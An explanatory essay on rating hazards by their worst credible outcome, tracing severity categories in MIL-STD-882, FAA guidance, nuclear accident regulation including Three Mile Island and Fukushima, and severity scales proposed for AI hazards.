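# Rating AI hazards by their worst credible outcome

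## What a severity rating is, and how the US military standard words it

System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents. Its practitioners search a design for conditions that could hurt people, destroy property or damage the environment, and they try to remove or control those conditions. They can rarely deal with everything at once, so they rank what they find, partly by how likely an accident is and partly by its severity, meaning how bad the consequences would be. Many engineers learn to judge severity by the worst credible outcome, which is the most severe consequence that assessors judge could reasonably happen. They set aside the worst conceivable outcome, which is the most severe consequence anyone can describe, however unlikely. For example, a faulty office kettle could credibly scald somebody. It could also conceivably start a fire that destroys a city,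 but if engineers rated severity by outcomes like that, a kettle would get the same rating as a reactor.

A credibility test is the rule or judgment used to decide which outcomes count as credible. Assessors who exclude too many outcomes will fail to plan for some possible disasters, but if they exclude too few, they will see a possible disaster in nearly every hazard and be unable to set priorities. People who assess AI systems face the same choice, though their documents usually refer to plausible, foreseeable or material harms and seldom use the phrase "worst credible". Other fields have rated hazards by their worst credible outcome for decades, and the US military's safety standard shows both how this works and how unsettled the wording has been.

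### Hazards, mishaps and the matrix

The standard is MIL-STD-882, which dates from 1969 and covers the weapons, vehicles and other systems that the US military buys. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the edition in force, is known as 882E. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event or series of events that causes unintentional death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), or 882A, gives the example that fuel in an unwanted place is a hazard, while the fuel itself is not.

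Assessors give each hazard a severity category, from 1 (Catastrophic) to 4 (Negligible), and a probability level, from A (Frequent) to E (Improbable). A further level, F, is for hazards that designers have eliminated. The assessors then look the pair up in a risk matrix, a table that assigns each pair a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The risk level determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), a briefing on the new edition's definitions, lists the officials. The Component Acquisition Executive, who heads purchasing for a whole military department or agency, decides whether to accept a High risk. The Program Executive Office decides on a Serious risk, and the program's manager may accept a Medium or Low one.

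These are 882E's severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the harms in that row.

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to just under $10 million |
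| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs one or more work days | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The top category starts at a single death or a $10 million loss and has no further divisions, so a hazard that could kill one mechanic gets the same rating as one that could kill a thousand bystanders. Once assessors accept that one death is credible, the category gives them no reason to ask how much worse the outcome could be. Severity scales built for AI hazards need to account for that question. The money thresholds are conventions, and they change. In the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), or 882D, Catastrophic began at losses above $1 million, so a $5 million loss was Catastrophic until the threshold rose in 2012 and it became Critical.

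Severity also matters before anyone estimates a probability. In 882A and 882D, the Department of Defense advised that severity alone was generally enough to set priorities early in design, when the first aim is to design hazards out. Under 882E, the label "safety-critical" depends only on whether the severity is Catastrophic or Critical. For hazards in those two categories, the department tells programs to avoid relying solely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

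### Four wordings in thirty-five years

In 1977 the Department of Defense based severity on the "worst potential consequences" of a hazard, which, read literally, comes close to the worst conceivable outcome. The department's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), or 882C, uses "worst credible mishap" instead. *MIL-STD-882B* (1984) came between those two editions, so "credible" entered the standard in either 1984 or 1993. The 2000 edition has a milder phrase, "most reasonable credible mishap". The 2012 edition, 882E, drops the qualifier and tells assessors to "identify the potential for death or injury, environmental impact, or monetary loss".

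| Edition | What the severity category describes | What the probability level describes |
|---|---|---|
| 882A (1977) | Worst potential consequences | The hazard |
| 882C (1993) | Worst credible mishap | The hazard |
| 882D (2000) | Most reasonable credible mishap | The mishap |
| 882E (2012) | Potential consequences of a mishap | The mishap |

Neither 882C nor 882D includes "credible" among its definitions, so assessors had to decide what it meant, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators wrote their own definitions. The phrase also had less authority in 2000 than in 1993, because the Department of Defense put it in a non-mandatory appendix, although the main text told programs to use that appendix's tables unless otherwise specified.

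The right-hand column of the table shows why the word "credible" once mattered so much. Under the 1993 definitions, assessors paired the worst credible mishap with the probability that the hazard would arise, however unlikely the hazard was to lead to that mishap. An outcome was therefore given the full frequency of the hazard if assessors judged it credible, and was left out of the rating if they didn't. In 2000 the department attached probability to the mishap instead. Assessors could then include a rare outcome and give it a low probability, so the rating depended much less on whether they judged the outcome credible.

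It is unclear whether the department dropped the word for that reason. The foreword to 882E lists specific changes, including higher dollar values, the new "Eliminated" level and techniques for software, but not the severity wording. Rodriguez counted severity among the definitions that were critical to reaching consensus on the new edition, and wrote that 882D had not defined severity at all. But 882D's appendix did define "mishap severity", and the definition included "credible". The evidence is thin, but it seems more likely that the word was lost along with an optional appendix than that somebody argued against it.

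No later change to the standard has restored it. The department issued Change 1 to 882E on 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists new provisions on reducing harm to civilians in military operations, plus small edits to references, layout and contract language. None of the listed edits changes the severity rule. A year later DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. An edition F would follow only if the working group in charge recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. That edition seems not to have been published, since an instruction from the Department of the Air Force (2026) for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, dated 1 May 2026, still cites 882E with Change 1.

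The US military standard no longer includes the instruction to rate the worst credible mishap. Engineers who believe it does are remembering 882C, which the department replaced in 2000.

### One hazard, three ratings

An example shows what is at stake in the choice of outcome. Suppose an armoured vehicle has a heavy hatch with a latch that sometimes slips. Several times in the vehicle's life the hatch will drop on someone's hand and cost a crew member a day or more of work. Very rarely, it could strike someone's head and kill. The hand injury is Marginal in severity and Probable, the level for events that will occur several times in the life of an item. The death is Catastrophic and Improbable, a level that the Department of Defense generally takes to mean less than one in a million. Four cells of 882E's matrix bear on the case:

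| | Catastrophic | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | High | Serious |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium |

The hatch is a Serious risk if rated by the injury, but only a Medium risk if rated by the death. An assessor who rates only the worst outcome therefore reports the lower risk level. The program manager may then accept a risk that should have gone to the Program Executive Office, and the paperwork omits the recurring crushed hands. Under 882E, a representative of the people who will use the system must also formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, but this is not required for a Medium risk.

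If the assessor takes the severity from the death and the probability from the injury, the hatch becomes a High risk, and the decision goes to the head of acquisition. Catastrophic and Probable together describe a different hatch, one that kills several people during the life of each vehicle, so the rating is inaccurate even though it may feel cautious. 882E defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with the probability that it will occur, and both have to refer to the same mishap. The USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness defines risk for aircraft the same way.

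Some arithmetic gives the size of the error. If a hazard can lead to several outcomes, with harms *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then the expected harm is *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …, with each harm multiplied by its own probability. The mixed rating amounts to multiplying *s* from one outcome by *p* from another, a product that appears nowhere in the sum. In 882D the department put numbers on the levels: Probable meant a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 over an item's life, and Improbable a chance below 1 in a million. On those figures the mixed rating overstates the probability of a death at least ten-thousandfold. (The figures have troubles of their own. The same table describes a Probable event as one that "will occur several times in the life of an item", which is hard to square with a chance of at most 1 in 10.)

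It is better to rate the injury and the death separately and let the higher risk level govern. 882E allows for this, since its instructions refer to the "potential mishap(s)" of each hazard, but its section on assessing risk has no rule for choosing among several ratings. The entry for the death is worth keeping despite its lower risk level because it makes the hatch safety-critical, and a painted warning should not be the only protection for a safety-critical item. If assessors recorded only the Marginal injury, the hatch could be left with just the warning.

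The matrix rates Improbable events as Medium whether their severity is Catastrophic, Critical or Marginal, so severity hardly affects the rating at that end of the scale. Local versions can lower these ratings further. At the Arnold complex, the Department of the Air Force treats both Medium and Low risks under 882E as Low. A squadron commander or director may accept them, and they are reviewed every three years unless the system changes. High risks there need the approval of the complex's commander and a review every year.

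### Leveson's case against the matrix

All of this assumes that assessors can estimate the severity and likelihood they enter in the table. Nancy Leveson, a prominent safety engineer, doubts that they can. Her 2019 paper, *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, points out that when consequences are uncertain, a worst-case analysis gives every event a high severity, while rating the expected case may be too optimistic. Rating the worst credible outcome is meant as a compromise. But deciding whether an outcome is credible requires judging its likelihood, which Leveson thinks is what people do worst. Drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, she describes how people try to imagine a story in which the event happens and, if none comes easily to mind, may assume that it is impossible or highly unlikely. Assessors may therefore judge an outcome not credible because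 they can't easily imagine how it would happen.

Leveson's examples come from projects where her group applied STPA (systems theoretic process analysis), a method she developed. An STPA analyst starts from the losses to avoid, works out which actions by people or software could be unsafe, and then looks for what could cause each action, even when no component has failed. The group compared its results with the official safety assessments of the same systems.

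One was an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, the UH-60MU. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information Catastrophic in severity and Improbable in likelihood. The assessors had considered only two protections, duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson objected that duplicate hardware protects against parts that wear out at random, but not against a design error that both copies share. Rigorous development does not help if the programmers were given the wrong requirements, which is how nearly all accidents involving software begin, in Leveson's account. The assessors also rated several other losses as relatively unlikely, including loss of external and internal communications. Some of these had already contributed to Black Hawk accidents. In 1994, American F-15 fighters shot down Black Hawks in a friendly-fire accident that involved a loss of communication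 between the helicopter crew, the fighter pilots and the controllers aboard a radar plane. Leveson's group found realistic and fairly likely ways that every failure the official assessment had dismissed as improbable could happen.

The other system was the software-heavy positioning system of a new naval vessel. The navy relied on the official assessment, ignored the STPA results, and put the ship into operation. Within two months the ship collided with a nuclear submarine, and the damage was extensive. Leveson wrote that the accident sounded like one of the scenarios her group had identified.

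These cases are striking, but Leveson herself called the evidence anecdotal. She invented the rival method, chose the cases and made the comparisons. A method that generates many scenarios will sometimes produce one that resembles a later accident, and she did not report how many scenarios never happened. She also knew of no scientific evaluation of the matrix's accuracy, which is an awkward gap for a tool used to decide who may accept a risk of death.

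The cases also concern likelihood much more than severity. The Black Hawk assessors had already put the loss of flight information in the top severity category, so a stricter rule about worst outcomes would not have changed that rating. The weak part of their assessment was the likelihood rating, "Improbable". On 882E's matrix, moving a Catastrophic hazard from Improbable to Remote raises the risk from Medium to Serious, and moving it to Occasional raises it to High. Leveson observed that potentially catastrophic events with low estimated frequencies tend to get less attention than they deserve. There was a different problem with the severity ratings, because assessors often rated failures one at a time. A pilot may cope with losing altitude information, the heading or the radio, but may not cope with losing several at once in poor visibility, and no single entry in the matrix will show that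 combined risk.

Leveson proposed two changes to the matrix. The first is to rate hazards, such as flying too close to the ground, instead of component failures. Stakeholders list and rank the losses they care about, and analysts determine each hazard's severity by linking it to those losses. The second is to replace guesses about likelihood with a judgment of how strongly designers can control each cause. In the simplest version, causes that designers can eliminate score best, followed by those they can reduce through design, those that operators or the system can detect and mitigate, and those that only training and procedures can address. Leveson conceded that this ranking may be too simple. It also assumes that stronger controls make accidents less likely, which she thought more reasonable than assuming that old hardware failure rates will hold for new systems.

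A defender of the matrix could fairly answer that much of this criticism is about careless use. Leveson herself wrote that starting from losses and hazards is consistent with every edition of MIL-STD-882. The Air Force's instruction for the Arnold complex keeps a matrix, but it already requires analysts to address "the risk of the hazard not the failure" and recommends considering STPA for software and control systems. The Pentagon has shown no wish to drop the matrix. Its working group considered 31 outside standards as replacements for 882E, found one worth evaluating in full, and rejected it in December 2022. Hales listed the lack of a mandatory matrix among the reasons.

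Leveson's own practice also supports using worst-case severity, at least under some conditions. For a NASA study that compared hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions, her team rated each hazard by its worst-case loss to people, mission and equipment. Because the missions had no relevant history, the team replaced likelihood with experts' estimates of how effectively engineers could mitigate the hazard, and at what cost and difficulty. The crew presumably dies in many of the worst cases in space flight, but the ranking could still separate the designs because the prospects for mitigation differed between them and the experts had some means of judging those prospects.

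## Which accidents aviation and nuclear regulators counted as credible

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. Its air traffic staff assess changes to equipment and procedures before making them. The FAA's *Air Traffic Organization Safety Management System Manual*, issued in April 2008, defines "credible", which the US military standard did not do in 1993 or 2000. In the manual, "worst" means the most unfavourable conditions expected, such as extremely heavy traffic or extreme weather. "Credible" means that it is reasonable to expect that combination of extreme conditions within the operational lifetime of the change. Assessors then set severity by the worst credible outcome.

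Assessors can use a system's lifetime to judge what is credible. If a radar will serve for twenty years, a storm that arrives every five years is credible, and two unrelated once-in-a-century events on the same afternoon are not. But the definition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the manual. The FAA told assessors to ignore likelihood when they determined severity, even though nobody can decide what is reasonable to expect in a lifetime without estimating likelihood. The lowest probability level, Extremely Improbable, was for events so unlikely that assessors could assume a given item would never experience them. Read literally, the definition ruled out any outcome at that level as not credible, so it should not have been in the matrix.

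In other respects the manual was more careful than the military's 1993 edition. Assessors estimated how often the harm would occur at the worst credible severity, so the severity and likelihood ratings described the same accident. The FAA also warned that a milder outcome, such as the hatch crushing hands, may happen so much more often that it carries the higher risk. It rated the risk High, however improbable the event, if a single failure could cause a catastrophe or if one fault (such as a bug in software that every backup computer runs) could disable several components together.

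The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2016) warns assessors that "possible is not necessarily the same as credible". They should consider the defences already in place, the history of similar changes and any quantitative data, then picture the accident and count how many controls would have to fail in turn. That last step relies on the kind of imagination Leveson distrusts. History can also mislead, and elsewhere the manual tells assessors to challenge the idea that what has not happened yet will not happen.

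The 2016 edition also has a table of worst credible severities for equipment failures, so that assessors need not start from nothing. The FAA drew the ratings from safety analyses it had made when it acquired the equipment. They run from Minimal through Minor, Major and Hazardous to Catastrophic, and they depend on how the equipment fails and in what conditions. These are some of the entries, in simplified wording:

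| Equipment | Failure | Conditions | Worst credible severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument approach guidance | Stops working | Good visibility | Minimal |
| Instrument approach guidance | Stops working | Very poor visibility, near touchdown | Hazardous |
| Instrument approach guidance | Misleads the pilot into flying too low to clear obstacles | Poor visibility | Catastrophic |
| Radio link to pilots | One frequency lost | Light traffic | Minor |
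| Radio link to pilots | Several frequencies lost | Heavy traffic | Hazardous |
| Weather detection | Misses dangerous weather | Any | Major |

Misleading guidance gets a worse rating than no guidance, because a pilot who knows the signal has gone can usually abandon the landing. The last row is harder to accept. Wind shear, a sudden change in wind, had already brought down airliners, including Delta Air Lines Flight 191 at Dallas in 1985, yet the worst credible severity of failing to detect such weather is only a "significant reduction in safety margin". The rating makes sense if other defences, such as onboard wind shear detectors and pilot training, work. The FAA called the table a starting point and said the right severity could be higher or lower, but a busy panel could easily copy the rating without checking those defences.

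### From one worst outcome to every outcome

The FAA has since stopped relying on a single worst outcome for assessments that involve several of its offices. Under its *Safety Risk Management Policy* (Order 8040.4C, 2023), a team determines the severity of each effect of a hazard, estimates its likelihood and plots it on the matrix. The team then assigns the hazard the highest risk level among the plotted points. If a point falls close to a boundary, the team should consider adding in the probabilities of all the more severe effects. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024) explains that teams need to see every outcome to find the highest risk, and that different outcomes may need different remedies.

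The order also replaces the word "credible" with a numerical cut-off. Teams need not consider a potential effect if its probability is below 1 × 10⁻¹¹. The order's likelihood scale is per flight hour, and at 10 million flight hours a year, an effect at the cut-off would occur about once in 10,000 years. Teams therefore have to consider far rarer outcomes than under the old test, which covered the lifetime of one change.

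Under another provision, a team whose analysis rests largely on expert judgment may not rate an effect below Improbable, a level that ends at 1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The team therefore needs measurements or a calculation to put an outcome below the cut-off and exclude it. This improves on asking a panel what seems reasonable, but it applies only to outcomes that somebody has thought of. The 2024 guidance also limits the final analysis to "reasonable" hazards, so some of the old discretion remains. Individual offices may keep their own methods, and the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), the air traffic edition issued in July, still has a section on determining whether a hazard's effects are credible.

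### Probability limits for aircraft

Engineers who certify airliners classify each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, and the class sets the highest probability they may accept. The usual limits per flight hour are 1 in 100,000 for a Major failure condition, 1 in 10 million for a Hazardous one and 1 in a billion for a Catastrophic one. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the certification guidance in use until August 2024, the FAA expressed the requirement for catastrophic failure conditions in words, as "extremely improbable". An engineer has to show that a catastrophe is rare enough and can't just dismiss it as not credible.

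The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a short calculation set out by the International Federation of Airworthiness. It starts from a target of no more than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, and an assumption that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target equally among them allows each to occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The 100 is a round assumption, so the limit is approximate.

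Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. US airlines flew about 18 million hours a year between 2009 and 2018, and at that pace a billion hours would take 55 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of smaller parts, for which they have data, and the result depends on whether those parts fail independently. The regulations partly guard against errors in this estimate by also requiring that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, whatever its estimated probability.

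The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability limits, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the odds of one. Manufacturers must instead include particular design features or demonstrate the equipment's reliability.

The limits also fail if engineers put a failure in the wrong severity class. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down, acting on one sensor at a time. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended activation in normal flight as Major because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem. Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the many cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Had Boeing rated the failure Catastrophic,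 the ban on single failures would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Congress later told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does this.

### The maximum credible accident

Nuclear regulators used the idea of a credible accident to decide where companies could build reactors. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued its reactor siting rules. Applicants had to assume a major accident at least as hazardous as any considered credible. Engineers called this the maximum credible accident. For a water-cooled reactor, they usually assumed that a large pipe would break completely, the cooling water would escape and the fuel would melt.

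The applicant then calculated how far away people had to be. A person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area for the first two hours could receive no more than 25 rem (about 250 millisieverts) to the whole body. A second zone around it, with few residents, had to meet the same limit for as long as the radioactive cloud took to pass. In *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (1962), DiNunno and colleagues at the Commission supplied the standard assumptions that all of the fuel's radioactive noble gases, half of its iodine and 1 per cent of its solids would escape into the containment building, and that the building would leak a thousandth of its contents a day.

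This accident was severe inside the building but fairly mild outside, because the calculation assumed that containment would hold. By the mid-1960s, companies were proposing much larger reactors, and the Commission's advisers realised that a molten core might breach the building. Regulators responded by demanding better emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. Over the same years, "design basis accident", meaning an accident that a plant must be designed to withstand, replaced the older term. The new term was more accurate because it did not imply that nothing worse could reasonably happen, but many people continued to treat the two ideas as the same.

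### Class 9 accidents and Three Mile Island

After Congress required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, the Atomic Energy Commission proposed in December 1971 to sort reactor accidents into nine classes for these reviews. Class 8 contained the design basis accidents, which safety systems were designed to handle, and Class 9 contained successive failures more severe than those. The Commission accepted that a Class 9 accident could have severe consequences, but considered the probability so low that applicants did not need to discuss such accidents. It had no thorough calculation of that probability, and the study that attempted one did not begin until the next year.

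The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed two American plants using an early form of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each accident sequence happens and how much harm it does. Rasmussen's team started with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. To estimate the chance of a system failing, they worked backwards to the faulty parts and human errors that could cause it. If an initiating event happens *f* times a year, the first safety system fails with probability *p*₁, and the second then fails with probability *p*₂, the sequence happens *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ times a year.

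The team estimated that a core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of a reactor's operation. This was rare, but frequent enough to cast doubt on the Class 9 exclusion in a country planning hundreds of reactors. Safety reviews had concentrated on a large pipe break, but small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error turned out to contribute more to the risk. The focus on a single worst credible accident had drawn attention away from likelier causes of a core melt.

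In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation, withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

Two months later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the reactor's condition and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident went well beyond the design basis and followed the kind of sequence Rasmussen's team had singled out, a small leak made worse by human error. Containment held, however, and people nearby received very small doses. The accident therefore discredited the Class 9 exclusion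 but supported, at least for that reactor, the assumption behind the 1962 siting rules.

The exclusion had also affected emergency planning. The presidential commission on the accident found that regulators had given such planning low priority, partly because they trusted the reactors' safeguards and partly because they did not want to alarm the public. In June 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew the 1971 proposal and told its staff to include core-melt accidents in environmental reviews, with similar attention to their probabilities and consequences. Although regulators did not require plants to withstand such accidents, new rules that summer required plans to protect people within about 10 miles of a plant and to control contaminated food and water within about 50 miles.

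### A tsunami above the credible maximum

The tsunami that hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, in 2011 exceeded the maximum its operator had treated as credible. According to the Japanese government investigation committee's *Interim Report* (2011), the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) assumed a highest tsunami of 3.1 metres when it applied to build the plant in the 1960s. That was the level recorded at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The ground around the first four reactors stood 10 metres above the reference sea level, and on 11 March 2011 the water there reached between 11.5 and 15.5 metres.

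The flood disabled the seawater pumps, most of the backup generators and the electrical switchgear, and three cores melted. Japanese safety guidance from 1990 had told designers they need not consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, because they could expect it to be restored. About 150,000 people left their homes. Emergency plans covered the area within 8 to 10 kilometres of the plant, but the government extended the evacuation to 20 kilometres on the second day.

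In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi site if a great earthquake occurred offshore, as government seismologists had said it might. Managers doubted that assumption because no such earthquake was on record there, and they asked a committee of civil engineers to study the question further. The company had not built new defences by the time the tsunami came. The worst outcome had moved from conceivable to arguably credible, but the company judging whether it was credible would also have to pay for the defences. Further up the coast, the Onagawa plant faced a wave of about 13 metres and shut down safely, largely because its builders had chosen ground nearly 15 metres high, well above their original estimate of about 3 metres for the highest tsunami.

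### What probabilistic risk assessment can settle

Excluding an accident as incredible takes it out of design and often out of emergency planning, but regulators have to stop somewhere because someone can always describe a worse accident. Probabilistic risk assessment lets assessors keep a rare accident on the list and give it a low weight. It also shows when a rough estimate is enough. Suppose a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level would almost certainly melt a core. An owner who wants to keep the risk of a meltdown below 1 in 20,000 a year then only needs to ask whether such a tsunami could be more frequent than that. At Fukushima the evidence could not rule it out, which was reason enough to act, or at least to move the generators.

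The method needs a lot of data on how often initiating events happen, how often parts fail, how operators behave under stress, and how containment responds to a melting core. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, but great earthquakes are so rare that geologists have to estimate their frequency from old chronicles and layers of sand.

Failures with a shared cause are also difficult to estimate. Suppose each of two backup generators fails once in every 100 attempts to start it. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if 5 per cent of the failures come from something that stops both generators, such as a flooded basement, both will fail about once in 1,700 attempts. That small share makes a double failure about six times as likely, and analysts often have few cases from which to estimate the share.

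Operating experience gives a crude check on the estimate by Rasmussen's team of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's power reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, with three accidents that destroyed or badly damaged the cores of large commercial plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimated rate. Three accidents in very different reactors cannot show that the estimate was wrong for the two American plants the team studied, but they do suggest that nobody should treat the calculated rate as a measured fact.

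The calculation also does not determine how much risk is acceptable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that in 1986, when it set the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of sudden accidental death. Analysts still need a cut-off below which they stop examining accident sequences, such as the FAA's 1 × 10⁻¹¹, but they can now state it as a number that others can dispute. The Commission still uses design basis accidents alongside the probabilities.

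After Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a measure that depends less on predicting the cause of an accident. In March 2012 it ordered American plants to prepare to cool their reactors and spent fuel through a long loss of power, whatever natural event caused it. Plants bought portable pumps and generators and had to store them where a flood would not reach, so they again had to decide how high the water could credibly rise.

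## Severity scales built for AI hazards

OpenAI's *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of Codex, a language model the company had trained to write computer code. It borrows much of its analysis from the US military standard, 882E. Khlaaf and colleagues first tested what Codex could do, because nobody yet understood how such models fail, then listed hazards and rated them with a risk matrix. They kept 882E's probability levels but rewrote its severity categories to include harms that a text generator might cause, such as manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination.

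The top category in Khlaaf and colleagues' scale, Catastrophic, covers death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", system loss and irreversible environmental damage. As in 882E, one death is enough and there is no higher category, so software that kills one patient gets the same severity rating as software that helps somebody start a pandemic. "Direct harm" lowers the threshold further. They define it broadly enough to include emotional injury and property damage, and one of their examples is abusive text that makes someone suffer. They probably meant something narrower, but read literally, the definition puts a cruel message in the same category as a global disaster and leaves little for the lower categories, which also cover injuries.

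Khlaaf and colleagues did not tell assessors to rate the worst credible outcome, or say which of a hazard's outcomes to rate. They also attached the probability to the hazard, as the Department of Defense did before 2000, so an assessor could again combine the severity of one outcome with the probability of another. These are three of their sample ratings, with the hazards in simplified wording:

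| Hazard | First rating | What the rating required | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex makes it easier to build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E (Catastrophic, Improbable) | Management review | 3E |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias | 2B (Critical, Probable) | Stop operations and fix immediately | 2C |
| Codex adds further bugs to code that already has some | 2B (Critical, Probable) | Stop operations and fix immediately | 2C |

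The team rated the weapons hazard Improbable because Codex could then write little beyond short, tightly specified pieces of code. It was sensible to worry more about biased code at the time, and the team warned that the weapons risk might grow as the model improved. To reduce the risk, it proposed limiting how many requests users could make and how much nested code Codex would produce. With these controls, the team lowered the severity from 1 to 3 and left the probability at E, the lowest level available. This revised rating is harder to follow, because the controls might make it less likely that someone builds a weapon, but a finished weapon would presumably kill as many people as before. Both ratings required a management review, so the change didn't affect the decision.

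Khlaaf published a risk matrix for AI-based systems the following year. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) listed it among several matrices for AI's harms to society, and strongly recommended that companies trying to build human-level AI use risk matrices. The paper loosely defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. But on the Codex scale, risks of that size fell in a category that began with a single death.

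### Bands for scenarios without precedent

One remedy is to extend the scale upwards and estimate a probability for each level of harm, as nuclear engineers do in probabilistic risk assessment. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why AI developers can't simply copy this method. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but they can't usefully divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

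Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors for bands instead of exact figures, with each band covering, for example, a tenfold range of likelihood or severity. On a severity scale with tenfold bands, one death and a million deaths are six bands apart. The estimates remain rough, but they can be precise enough to rank scenarios. If assessors give a scenario a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and estimate that it would kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is between 10 and 1,000. That places the scenario below one whose range starts at 5,000 expected deaths.

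Under this method, assessors work in two directions to choose a severity band for a scenario without precedent. They trace how the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and available actions could each lead to harm, and they trace harms to society back to the features of the system that could make them possible. They then break the scenario into parts, compare the parts with reference examples and write down every assumption. For example, even if no AI system has ever helped to poison a city's water, assessors could test whether a model produces working attack code and find out how quickly water companies notice intruders. For risks that nobody has thought of, the team recommends leaving an ample margin in the estimate.

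As in the nuclear version, assessors can include a far-fetched outcome and give it a low probability, but they still have to decide which scenarios to trace. They also have to be careful with reassuring test results because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, testing can only show the minimum a system can do. A failed attempt to draw out a capability does not prove that the capability is absent. The "Improbable" rating for Codex and weapons rested on this kind of evidence.

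It is unclear how accurate the bands are. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call the approach "robust and defensible" in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, but Wisakanto is a co-author, so their assessment is not independent. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they also report that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling and list the validation of risk models among the open questions.

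### Spreading 100 points over five levels

Assessors can also spread their rating across several outcomes instead of choosing one. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. Someone who expected moderate harm but could not rule out a disaster might put 60 points on Substantial, 30 on Severe and 10 on Catastrophic. The survey covered 24 risks, from biased decisions to cyberattacks, over the five years to 2030. The specialists divided their points twice, once assuming no new precautions against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective ones.

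The study used the Delphi method, which Koessler and Schuett had strongly recommended. Experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. This is a shortened version of three of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
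|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
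| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

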